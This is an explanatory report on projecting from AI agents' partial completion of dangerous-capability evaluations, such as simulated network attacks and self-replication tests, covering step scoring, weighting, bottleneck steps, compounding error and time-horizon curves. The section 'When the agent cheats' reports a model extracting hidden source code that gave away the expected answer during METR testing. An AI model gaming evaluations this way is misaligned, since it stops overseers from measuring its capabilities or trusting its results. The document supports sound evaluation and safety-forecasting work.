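# Forecasting when AI systems will complete dangerous tasks from how far they get today

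## What partial completion is and why evaluators project from it

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could carry out harmful work, whether or not someone asked it to. Examples include breaking into a company's network, planning a risky biological experiment, or copying itself onto servers without authorisation. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, as do outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tested leading models since November 2023. Many of the tasks are long, and a model often gets through the early part of one and then stalls or runs out of time. This leaves the evaluator with a partial result, such as seven of an attack's ten steps. Evaluators use such results to try to estimate how likely the model is to finish the task and when later models will finish it.

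Evaluators project from partial completion because a test scored only as pass or fail shows zero until the first success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent case, a simulated attack on a hardened company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and its two successors succeeded in every completed run, a change that could not be predicted from the earlier pass rate. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

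Long tasks tend to produce jumps of this kind. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that one mistake can derail a whole attempt, so a slightly lower error rate can dramatically increase the number of finished tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order, and a model has the same chance of passing each step it reaches. At a 50% chance per step, it passes one step on average and finishes about one attempt in a thousand. At 70%, it passes 2.3 steps and finishes about 3% of the time. At 90%, it passes 5.9 steps and finishes 35% of the time. An evaluator who makes five attempts with the 70% model has an 87% chance of seeing five failures, which is also the likely result for the 50% model, even though the 70% model passes more than twice as many steps on average.

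More attempts would help, but they are expensive. Højmark and colleagues note that the expected number of attempts before one success is one divided by the chance of success, or about a thousand for the 50% model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand runs of one model on one task would cost $168,000.

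### How an agent evaluation works

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *scaffold*, which is software that prompts it repeatedly, passes its commands to tools such as a terminal or a web browser, and feeds back the results. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that any score measures the two together. The evaluator gives the agent a goal and a computing environment. A *run* is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent finishes, fails or uses up its budget.

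A *step* is one scored part of the task. Evaluators should score what the agent did, not what it reports. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated network with hidden "flags", snippets of text that an agent can find only by getting through the relevant part of the attack. *Partial completion* is the number or share of steps that a run completes, whether or not it reaches the end. *Full completion* means finishing the whole task in one run without help, and the *completion probability* is the chance that one run does so. The *step success rate* is the chance that an agent passes a step it has reached. A *bottleneck step* is so much harder than the rest that it decides whether the task gets finished. *Milestones* are prepared points partway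 through a task from which some evaluators also start agents.

Evaluators limit every run. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and the *token budget* is the maximum number a model may use in a run. Evaluators may also cap turns or hours. *RangeFactory* (2026), a large collection of simulated networks for testing attack agents, allows 300 turns and one hour. It counts a run as a failure if the model exhausts its budget, refuses, or stops early. A zero on such a test can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, ran out of turns or time, or declined the task.

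The limits differ widely between tests, even within one institution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its suite of shorter tasks and up to 100 million on its simulated networks. AISI thinks performance on the networks would probably still improve with more tokens. For this reason METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, treats a score as a curve that depends on spending. A result of "six steps out of ten" is one point on that curve and means little without the budget the evaluator used.

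*Elicitation* is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. METR (2024) asks evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a model or scaffold they have, and lists more computing and better handling of long contexts among the possible improvements. Details not usually thought of as elicitation matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points between the most and least generously resourced set-ups on a test of programming agents.

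Even when all of this is fixed, two runs of the same agent can end differently, so evaluators repeat them. AISI's trends report uses ten runs per task unless it notes otherwise. *RangeFactory* uses one run for each combination of model, network and level of information given, and averages over 1,148 network instances. This works well enough for comparing models, but one run on one network is very little evidence about how often an agent would break into that network.

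Testing a model on many tasks of different lengths can also show progress before the model can finish the longest ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then estimated each model's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, measured in human working time rather than how long the model ran. The 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds four times in five, was four to six times shorter. The *doubling time* is how long it takes for the best models' horizon to double. A time horizon gives no credit for partial completion, because Kwa and colleagues turned every graded score into a pass or a fail before fitting the curve. It is a different kind of evidence from a step count, though forecasters often use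 both.

### Ten steps, five runs

Suppose that an evaluator runs an agent five times on a ten-step task, with the steps in a fixed order, and that the runs get through 4, 4, 5, 5 and 9 steps. (The numbers are invented.)

On its own, the mean of 5.4 steps suggests that the model gets a little over halfway. The best run stopped one step short, which suggests that the model is close to success. The share of finished runs is 0%, from which a reader might conclude that the model cannot do the task at all. All three descriptions are accurate, but none of them is the completion probability.

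The share of runs that finished is the most direct estimate of the completion probability, but five runs are far too few to estimate it precisely. If the runs are independent, five failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a completion probability as high as 45%. The mean uses all the data, but an average of 54% of the steps completed is not a probability. Five other runs that completed 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 steps would have the same mean of 5.4, and they would suggest an obstacle after step six that no run had come close to passing.

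Two of the five runs stopped at step five, two stopped at step six, and one got as far as step ten and failed there. So the evaluator knows a fair amount about the early steps but almost nothing about the last four, on which any estimate of finishing depends. The agent might fail at step ten every time, or that one run might have been unlucky. AISI's published results for one 32-step simulated attack give the average number of steps completed, the range from the lowest to the highest run, and the number of runs out of ten that finished, so readers can at least see when the three disagree.

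A single run also differs from a *campaign*, a series of attempts at the same goal such as a determined user would make. If an agent's true completion probability is 10%, five runs will contain no success 59% of the time, yet someone who can make twenty independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one. Anthropic distinguishes between pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. A company selling a customer-service agent cares about pass^k. For an attacker who can tolerate failures, the relevant measure is pass@k, which can be high even for an agent that usually fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how fast the risk grows also depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. An agent that must start over after every failure has to complete the whole task in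 one unbroken run, whereas an agent that keeps its progress can continue from where it left off.

### Three inferences that often get merged

The argument "The model completed half of a simulated attack, so AI-run attacks are close" contains three inferences, and each can fail even if the others hold.

One inference is from the steps an agent has completed to its present chance of finishing the task. This is hard to estimate because steps usually differ in difficulty. In AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access to them. A real attempt would need all of these skills in sequence, so an average score across them overstates the agent's chance of finishing.

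Evaluators also project a date of full completion from the trend in how many steps successive models complete. They assume that models will come to complete the remaining steps at roughly the same pace as the earlier ones. AISI fits an exponential curve to a related trend, the time horizons of past models on cyber tasks, but adds that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

The last gap is between full completion in a test and harm in the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened network, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that this did not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. But harm can also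 occur without full completion, because a person may supply the step that the model cannot do. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts using only the internet.

To *overstate* risk is to err towards danger in one of these inferences, and to *understate* it is to err towards safety. What that means differs from one to the next:

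| Inference | What the evaluator estimates | Overstates risk if | Understates risk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present chance | Completion probability now, at a stated budget and level of elicitation | The estimate is above the true probability | The estimate is below it |
| Date | When the best models will reach a stated completion probability | The forecast date is too early | The forecast date is too late |
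| Harm | How likely damage is outside the test | The estimate is too high | The estimate is too low |

The words "at a stated budget and level of elicitation" matter because an estimate can be exactly right for a run of 2.5 million tokens and far too low for an attacker who uses forty times as many. The mistake is then applying that estimate to the attacker.

Errors in different inferences can also cancel. Suppose an evaluator puts the completion probability at 40% when it is really 10%, and assumes that 10% of test successes would carry over to a real target when 40% would. The product is 4% either way, so the estimate is right by luck. It will become wrong once someone corrects only one of the errors, or a better model changes only one of the quantities. Features of the test can also bias results in opposite directions. A low token budget makes the completion probability look lower than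 it would be for a well-funded user, while disabled safeguards make the public version of the model look more dangerous than it is.

### Which decisions depend on the answer

A developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know the chance that it would complete a dangerous task today, under the conditions that users will create. Those conditions may help the model more than the evaluator's do. AISI notes that scaffolds built by outsiders have reliably raised the performance of leading models on software tasks. Højmark and colleagues observe that even a small probability of success may be too high for tasks that pose a significant risk, and a handful of runs cannot measure a probability that small.

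Decisions about safeguards depend more on when a system will gain a dangerous capability. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to determine what protections their models need. Those protections take time to build and test. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. A forecast that puts the date too late shortens that period. One that puts it too early may lead a developer to hold back a useful model or put scarce effort into the wrong threat, and people who have heard several false alarms may discount the next one.

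Governments that issue public warnings have to judge harm as well, usually before they have good evidence of it. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress in cyber capability to inform how governments prepare, and it works with the NCSC, which advises businesses. In December 2026 the NCSC responded to the hardened-network result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience and, according to Engadget, to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. When Haigh issued that advice, he also cautioned that the test proved nothing about well-defended organisations. His advice is consistent with that caution because the measures he recommended, such as taking unpatchable old systems offline, are worth taking at a much lower probability of harm than a government would need before it could say that such attacks now work.

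## Dividing the task into steps and scoring them

Before an evaluator can report that an agent completed seven of ten steps, someone has to decide what the steps are and how much each counts toward the score. These decisions can change the score of a single run by tens of percentage points, and they affect any forecast based on that score.

### What counts as a step

A step needs a result that a grader can check, such as a file, a working login or a changed record. AISI's early cyber tests had only one such result per task, a hidden flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes one remedy, dividing the task into checkpoints fixed in advance.

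*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a test of AI agents on hacking puzzles, takes its steps from published solutions to the puzzles. Each step is a technical result, such as identifying a service or recovering a password, and the agent may use any tool to reach it. The security company Irregular recommends building each step around one main skill, such as reconnaissance or exploit development. According to *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular's description of a scoring system for simulated attacks, this lets an evaluator see which skill an agent lacked when it failed.

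The test's author must still choose how finely to divide the task, and that choice affects the score. Suppose a task has five easy steps followed by five hard ones, and an agent passes only the easy ones, scoring 50%. If the author had split each easy step into three, the same run would score 15 out of 20, or 75%. Reviewers can catch some of this padding. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reviewers check that each scored step marks meaningful progress rather than a shallow intermediate state.

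### Fixed order and other routes

Each hacking puzzle in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* has a single solution path, so the score shows roughly where the agent stopped. Because most larger tasks have several valid solutions, *OSWorld 2.0* checks the computer after the run and gives credit for every step whose result is present, regardless of the order in which the agent worked.

Scoring an agent against a rigid list of steps can badly understate what it did. In a 14-step attack, for example, an agent might complete steps 1 to 4, find an administrator's password in an old backup, skip to step 10 and get through step 12. A grader that stops at the first missed step records 4 of 14, or 29%. One that counts every listed step the agent performed records 7, or 50%. One that records how far into the network the agent got gives 12, or 86%. The last score is the most useful for forecasting when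 agents will finish the attack, because the agent no longer needs the steps it skipped. Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by defining each step as a state the attacker needs ("has administrator access to this server") instead of a way of reaching it. Prepared milestones have the same problem because they are also based on an assumed order.

Graders sometimes reject valid work. Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five published tests had recorded as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). In 16 of them (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the automatic grader had rejected its work. In one case, the agent had correctly listed the five items it was supposed to find.

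Loose checks cause the opposite error. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route.

### Weighting by count, hours or difficulty

Most partial scores are weighted averages. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 long command-line tasks, multiplies each step's score (from 0 to 1) by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight in tasks that need it.

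Weighting every step equally can make an agent look much further along than it is. Suppose a task has 32 steps, and an expert needs 18 minutes for each of the first 20 and 70 minutes for each of the last 12. The first 20 steps take the expert 6 hours and the last 12 take 14. An agent that completes the first 20 has done 62.5% of the steps, but those steps make up only 30% of the expert's time.

The step count is better for checking whether a new model got further than the last one on the same task. The hours are more useful for estimating how much skilled work the agent would save a person who could do the rest, which here is 6 hours, with 14 left to do. Neither figure is the probability that the agent will complete the whole task.

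Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress is measured in steps or in hours of expert work. If each new model completes four more steps, the third new model will complete the whole task. But four of the early steps represent only 1.2 hours of expert work. If each new model instead adds 1.2 hours, completing the remaining 14 hours will take twelve models.

Weighting by hours also has a weakness, because tasks that are quick for people can be hard for AI agents. Of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* calls a task easy if the agents' average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. Closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen takes a person a moment, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may keep clicking where the window used to be.

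Irregular weights steps by difficulty instead. Its raters judge how hard each step would be for a human, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 on which difficulty rises roughly exponentially. To combine ratings, Irregular adds their exponentials and takes the logarithm, so the total depends mostly on the hardest part. Two skills rated 3.0 within one step combine to 3.7, while skills rated 3.0 and 1.9 combine to only 3.2. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step imitation of a known espionage group's methods, the hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole attack scores 5.4, including 0.8 for planning and coordination. Irregular rates the test itself, before any model attempts it. The ratings give an evaluator a reasonable guess about where agents will get stuck, which the evaluator can then check against the runs.

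Some failures should cancel credit the agent has already earned. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, gives a task a score of zero if the agent fails a mandatory check. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, puts its largest weights on safety checks, so that an agent cannot make up for leaking personal information by completing many routine sub-tasks. In a simulated attack, setting off an alarm might be a reason to cancel earlier credit, since a real attacker could lose everything gained so far.

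### Finding the bottleneck step

Whatever the weights, a single score cannot show whether the agent struggles a little everywhere or fails at one place. For that, an evaluator needs the step success rates. Here are invented results from 20 runs of a six-step task with a fixed order:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed it | Step success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
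| 2 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The average run completed 3.1 of the 6 steps, or 52%. If the evaluator divided the number of passes at each step by all 20 runs, steps 4, 5 and 6 would have pass rates of 10%, 10% and 5% and would look about equally hard. Dividing by the number of runs that reached each step shows that step 4 is the bottleneck. A model that improved only on the first three steps could raise the number of runs reaching step 4 from 18 to at most 20, so it would still rarely finish the task.

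The success rates after step 4 come from only two runs. Two passes in two attempts at step 5 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 22%. One of these steps could be a second bottleneck, so an evaluator who assumes that everything after step 4 is easy may overstate the risk.

When a test has no fixed order of steps, evaluators need another way to establish what the agent reached. For *OSWorld 2.0*, the evaluators identified ten kinds of difficulty, such as information that changes during the task, and labelled runs "Handled", "Blocked" or "Untested" for each. "Blocked" means that the agent met the difficulty and failed because of it. "Untested" covers runs that never got there, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. Without that label, evaluators would attribute failures to difficulties the agent never met.

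The place where a run ends can also be misleading, because an agent that copies down a wrong address at step 2 may not fail until step 5. Dong and colleagues therefore assign each failure to the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful, even when its later effects are more obvious. Doing this by hand takes time, and Ghanem suggests using automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck across hundreds or thousands of runs. Those graders also need checking. On the longer conversations in *Bank-World*, the model with the highest average score changed when a different AI model did the grading, though the differences were too small to be conclusive.

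### Partial and full scores in *OSWorld 2.0*

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, shows how far apart a model's partial and full-completion scores can be. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several accounts or rebuilding a mechanical part from an engineering drawing. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The tasks are not attacks, but they raise the same scoring problem. Each has about 27 scored steps on average, which the paper calls checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of credit the agent earns per task, and the full-completion score is the percentage of tasks on which it earns full credit.

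The best result came from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 turns and permission to take several actions per turn. It had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Partial scores and completion rates can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). None of the models whose results the paper breaks down by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although partial scores on the longest tasks stayed high. Dangerous-capability evaluations use long tasks of this kind, so a high partial score is weak evidence that an agent is close to finishing one.

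Some tests count a run as a success when it is close to a perfect score. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the best model, Grok 4.5, scored 0.51 on average. It passed 28.3% of the tasks if 0.95 counts as a pass, and 19.6% if only a perfect score does. Across all 17 models, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 50 scored higher. Li and colleagues expect such near misses to give early warning of progress that pass rates do not yet show. That seems plausible, but it depends on which checks the agent missed, because a run that scored 0.94 might have a formatting error or might lack the main result the task required.

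The two kinds of score are easy to confuse in announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The corresponding figure from June is 54.8%. Comparing the new score with June's completion rate of 20.6% would make it look as if the completion rate had more than tripled within three months. Even the two partial scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used an August version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that used the same version, puts that offline set at 82 of the 108 tasks.

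The 72.6% can still be compared with the other scores in OpenAI's table, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same offline set. The table gives no full-completion rate for any of the models. OpenAI notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so its OSWorld 2.0 figures can't be compared directly with those in the table.

### When the agent cheats

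An agent can also earn credit without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that the ability to run code gives agents many new ways to find unintended solutions.

In June 2026 this problem decided the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

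| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. The model's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

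Each rule has a predictable bias. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success overstates that ability because real work rarely comes with a hidden answer to copy. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps to explain an upper limit equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better. Until then, an evaluator should publish the result under each rule.

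Cheating is harder to distinguish from legitimate success in simulated attacks, because finding an unintended way in is part of the skill being tested. An agent deserves credit for breaking into the target network by a route the designers overlooked. Breaking into the grading software shows a worrying ability, but it doesn't show whether the agent could complete the attack.

### What to record

Later readers can redo most of these choices if the evaluator records enough detail. The score sheet should show where each run ended and why: a failed attempt, an exhausted budget, a refusal, an early stop or cheating. To work out step success rates, readers need the number of runs that reached each step and the number that passed it. They can't calculate those rates from only the average, lowest and highest runs, which AISI publishes for its 32-step attack.

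Scoring should also mark failures that the test environment caused. Dong and colleagues found that 7 of their 150 recorded failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. In another 16, the checkers had rejected valid results, so 23 of the recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong. The audit covered only failures, so it did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

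A broken step is especially dangerous to a forecast because it looks like a bottleneck, with every run that reaches it stopping there. To tell the two apart, something other than the agent has to attempt the task. Two people complete each *OSWorld 2.0* task from start to finish before the test includes it, and Li and colleagues require a reference solution that earns a perfect score.

When the environment causes only some of the failures, the evaluator can correct the success rate for the affected step and keep the rest of the data. Suppose a server crash caused 4 of the 16 failures at step 4 of the six-step example. Removing those four runs from step 4 changes its success rate to 2 out of 14, or 14%, but they still count as passes at steps 1 to 3. This requires logs of what happened, including screenshots, the tools' responses and the time of each action. Dong and colleagues audited 150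 runs, and for 5 of them they could not tell from the published evidence whether the agent had really failed.

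## Calculating the chance of finishing from success on single steps

An evaluator can get step success rates from a good score sheet. The simplest formula for converting them into a completion probability needs only two numbers.

Suppose a task has n steps in a fixed order, an agent passes each step it reaches with the same probability p, and the first failure ends the run. The agent passes the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p^2, and all n with probability p^n, which is the completion probability. The mean number of steps completed comes from the same powers. A run completes at least one step with probability p, at least two with probability p^2, and so on, and adding up these probabilities gives the mean:

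p + p^2 + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p)

For a task of 32 steps, the length of the AISI attack mentioned earlier, the formula gives:

| Step success rate (p) | Mean steps completed | Share of the 32 steps | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 27% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 48% | 19.4% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 73% | 52.4% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 85% | 72.5% |

An evaluator can estimate p by dividing the number of steps passed by the number attempted. The five invented runs of 4, 4, 5, 5 and 9 steps on a ten-step task contain 27 passes and 5 failures, so the estimate of p is 27/32, or 0.84, and the chance of finishing, p^10, is 18%. This is more informative than reporting that 0% of runs finished, but it is very uncertain, because the same data are compatible with a p from about 0.70 to 0.95, and so with a chance of finishing from about 3% to 58%.

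Even that range assumes the formula is correct. The formula also gives an 18% chance of finishing for the runs of 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 steps, although those runs suggested an obstacle after step six.

### Why finished runs rise so suddenly

When p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the mean number of steps in the table slightly less than doubles, but the completion probability grows more than fivefold. A run must pass every step to finish, so the improvement in p compounds across all 32 steps.

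By the same formula, an agent can finish a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. That is about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that improvements which look negligible on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, for example, makes the task length about ten times longer.

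Real agents follow the formula only loosely. In the same paper's experiments, accuracy per step changed over the course of a task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents on families of tasks with more and more steps. Success declined sharply, as expected, but agents broke down at different points in different domains. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

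### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers argued over this arithmetic before they applied it to agents. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps came from the choice of metric.

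For example, suppose a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is p^5, which is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when it is 0.7 and 59% when it is 0.9. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the same models' scores would rise steadily. Quanta Magazine reported that Schaeffer and his co-authors found this kind of gradual improvement in real models, but that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

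*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that anyone can invent a continuous partial-credit score for a task by ignoring the task's structure, and that such a score may not measure progress towards learning the task. For example, if the right answer is 21, a digit-by-digit score treats 22 and 31 as equally wrong, although 31 is ten times further off. Counting completed steps has the same weakness when the steps have little to do with what makes the task hard.

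Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models at different stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability each model gave to the correct answer. Scores still began to improve only after the model's training loss (its error in predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models' scores on an addition task still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure of error. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

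A forecaster should therefore expect two kinds of jump in finished runs. The first comes from a smooth rise in p, which step counts will show in advance. The second happens when a new model suddenly acquires a skill that one step requires. In that case p itself jumps at that step, and forecasters can't predict the jump from earlier step counts.

### A constant failure rate per minute of human work

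Most tasks do not divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring tasks in human working time. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a person would need. With many very short steps, p^n becomes an exponential curve:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks should finish 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

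The same curve also determines the ratios between an agent's horizons. An agent succeeds 80% of the time when t/h equals ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. Ord judged that the curve fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, even though it has one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The ratios that Kwa and colleagues measured were below a third.

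A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, the model's estimated time horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The ratio is 0.09, whereas a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. METR said the model did relatively well on longer tasks, which flattened its success curve. According to a comment in the discussion, it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen, a rise that no curve that only falls with task length can reproduce. The two-to-four-hour group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks, so the kind of task may have mattered more than its length.

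Much of the gap may also come from how METR fits its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. As a test, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human completion times also lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% horizon.

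For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise from 0.09 to 0.29, close to what Ord predicts for a constant failure rate. The ratio is therefore only weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

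Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. For a task of length t and a model with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success is 0.5^((t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

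The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two versions predict:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

Many dangerous tasks are longer than the agent's horizon. If k is 0.6, a forecaster who assumes a constant failure rate will underestimate the chance of success on these tasks, in this example by a factor of three.

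It is unclear from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the horizon under the logistic curve, and he considers horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

A more basic problem, which Ord raised in a footnote in 2025, is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the rest. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give only 12% at four. The failure rate appears to fall because almost all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier kind, not because the agent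 becomes more reliable as it works.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026, preprint) proves that a failure rate that rises within each task is compatible with both METR's logistic curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve. Zhao then used repeated runs to test whether the rate rises or falls. If the rate is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed at two runs of a one-hour task as at one run of an equally demanding two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so the pair of short runs should succeed less often than the long run, and the reverse should hold if the rate rises.

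In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five leading models in the original data release, the comparison pointed to a rising rate. The newer release is less clear, since none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one. Without that assumption, a rising rate may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

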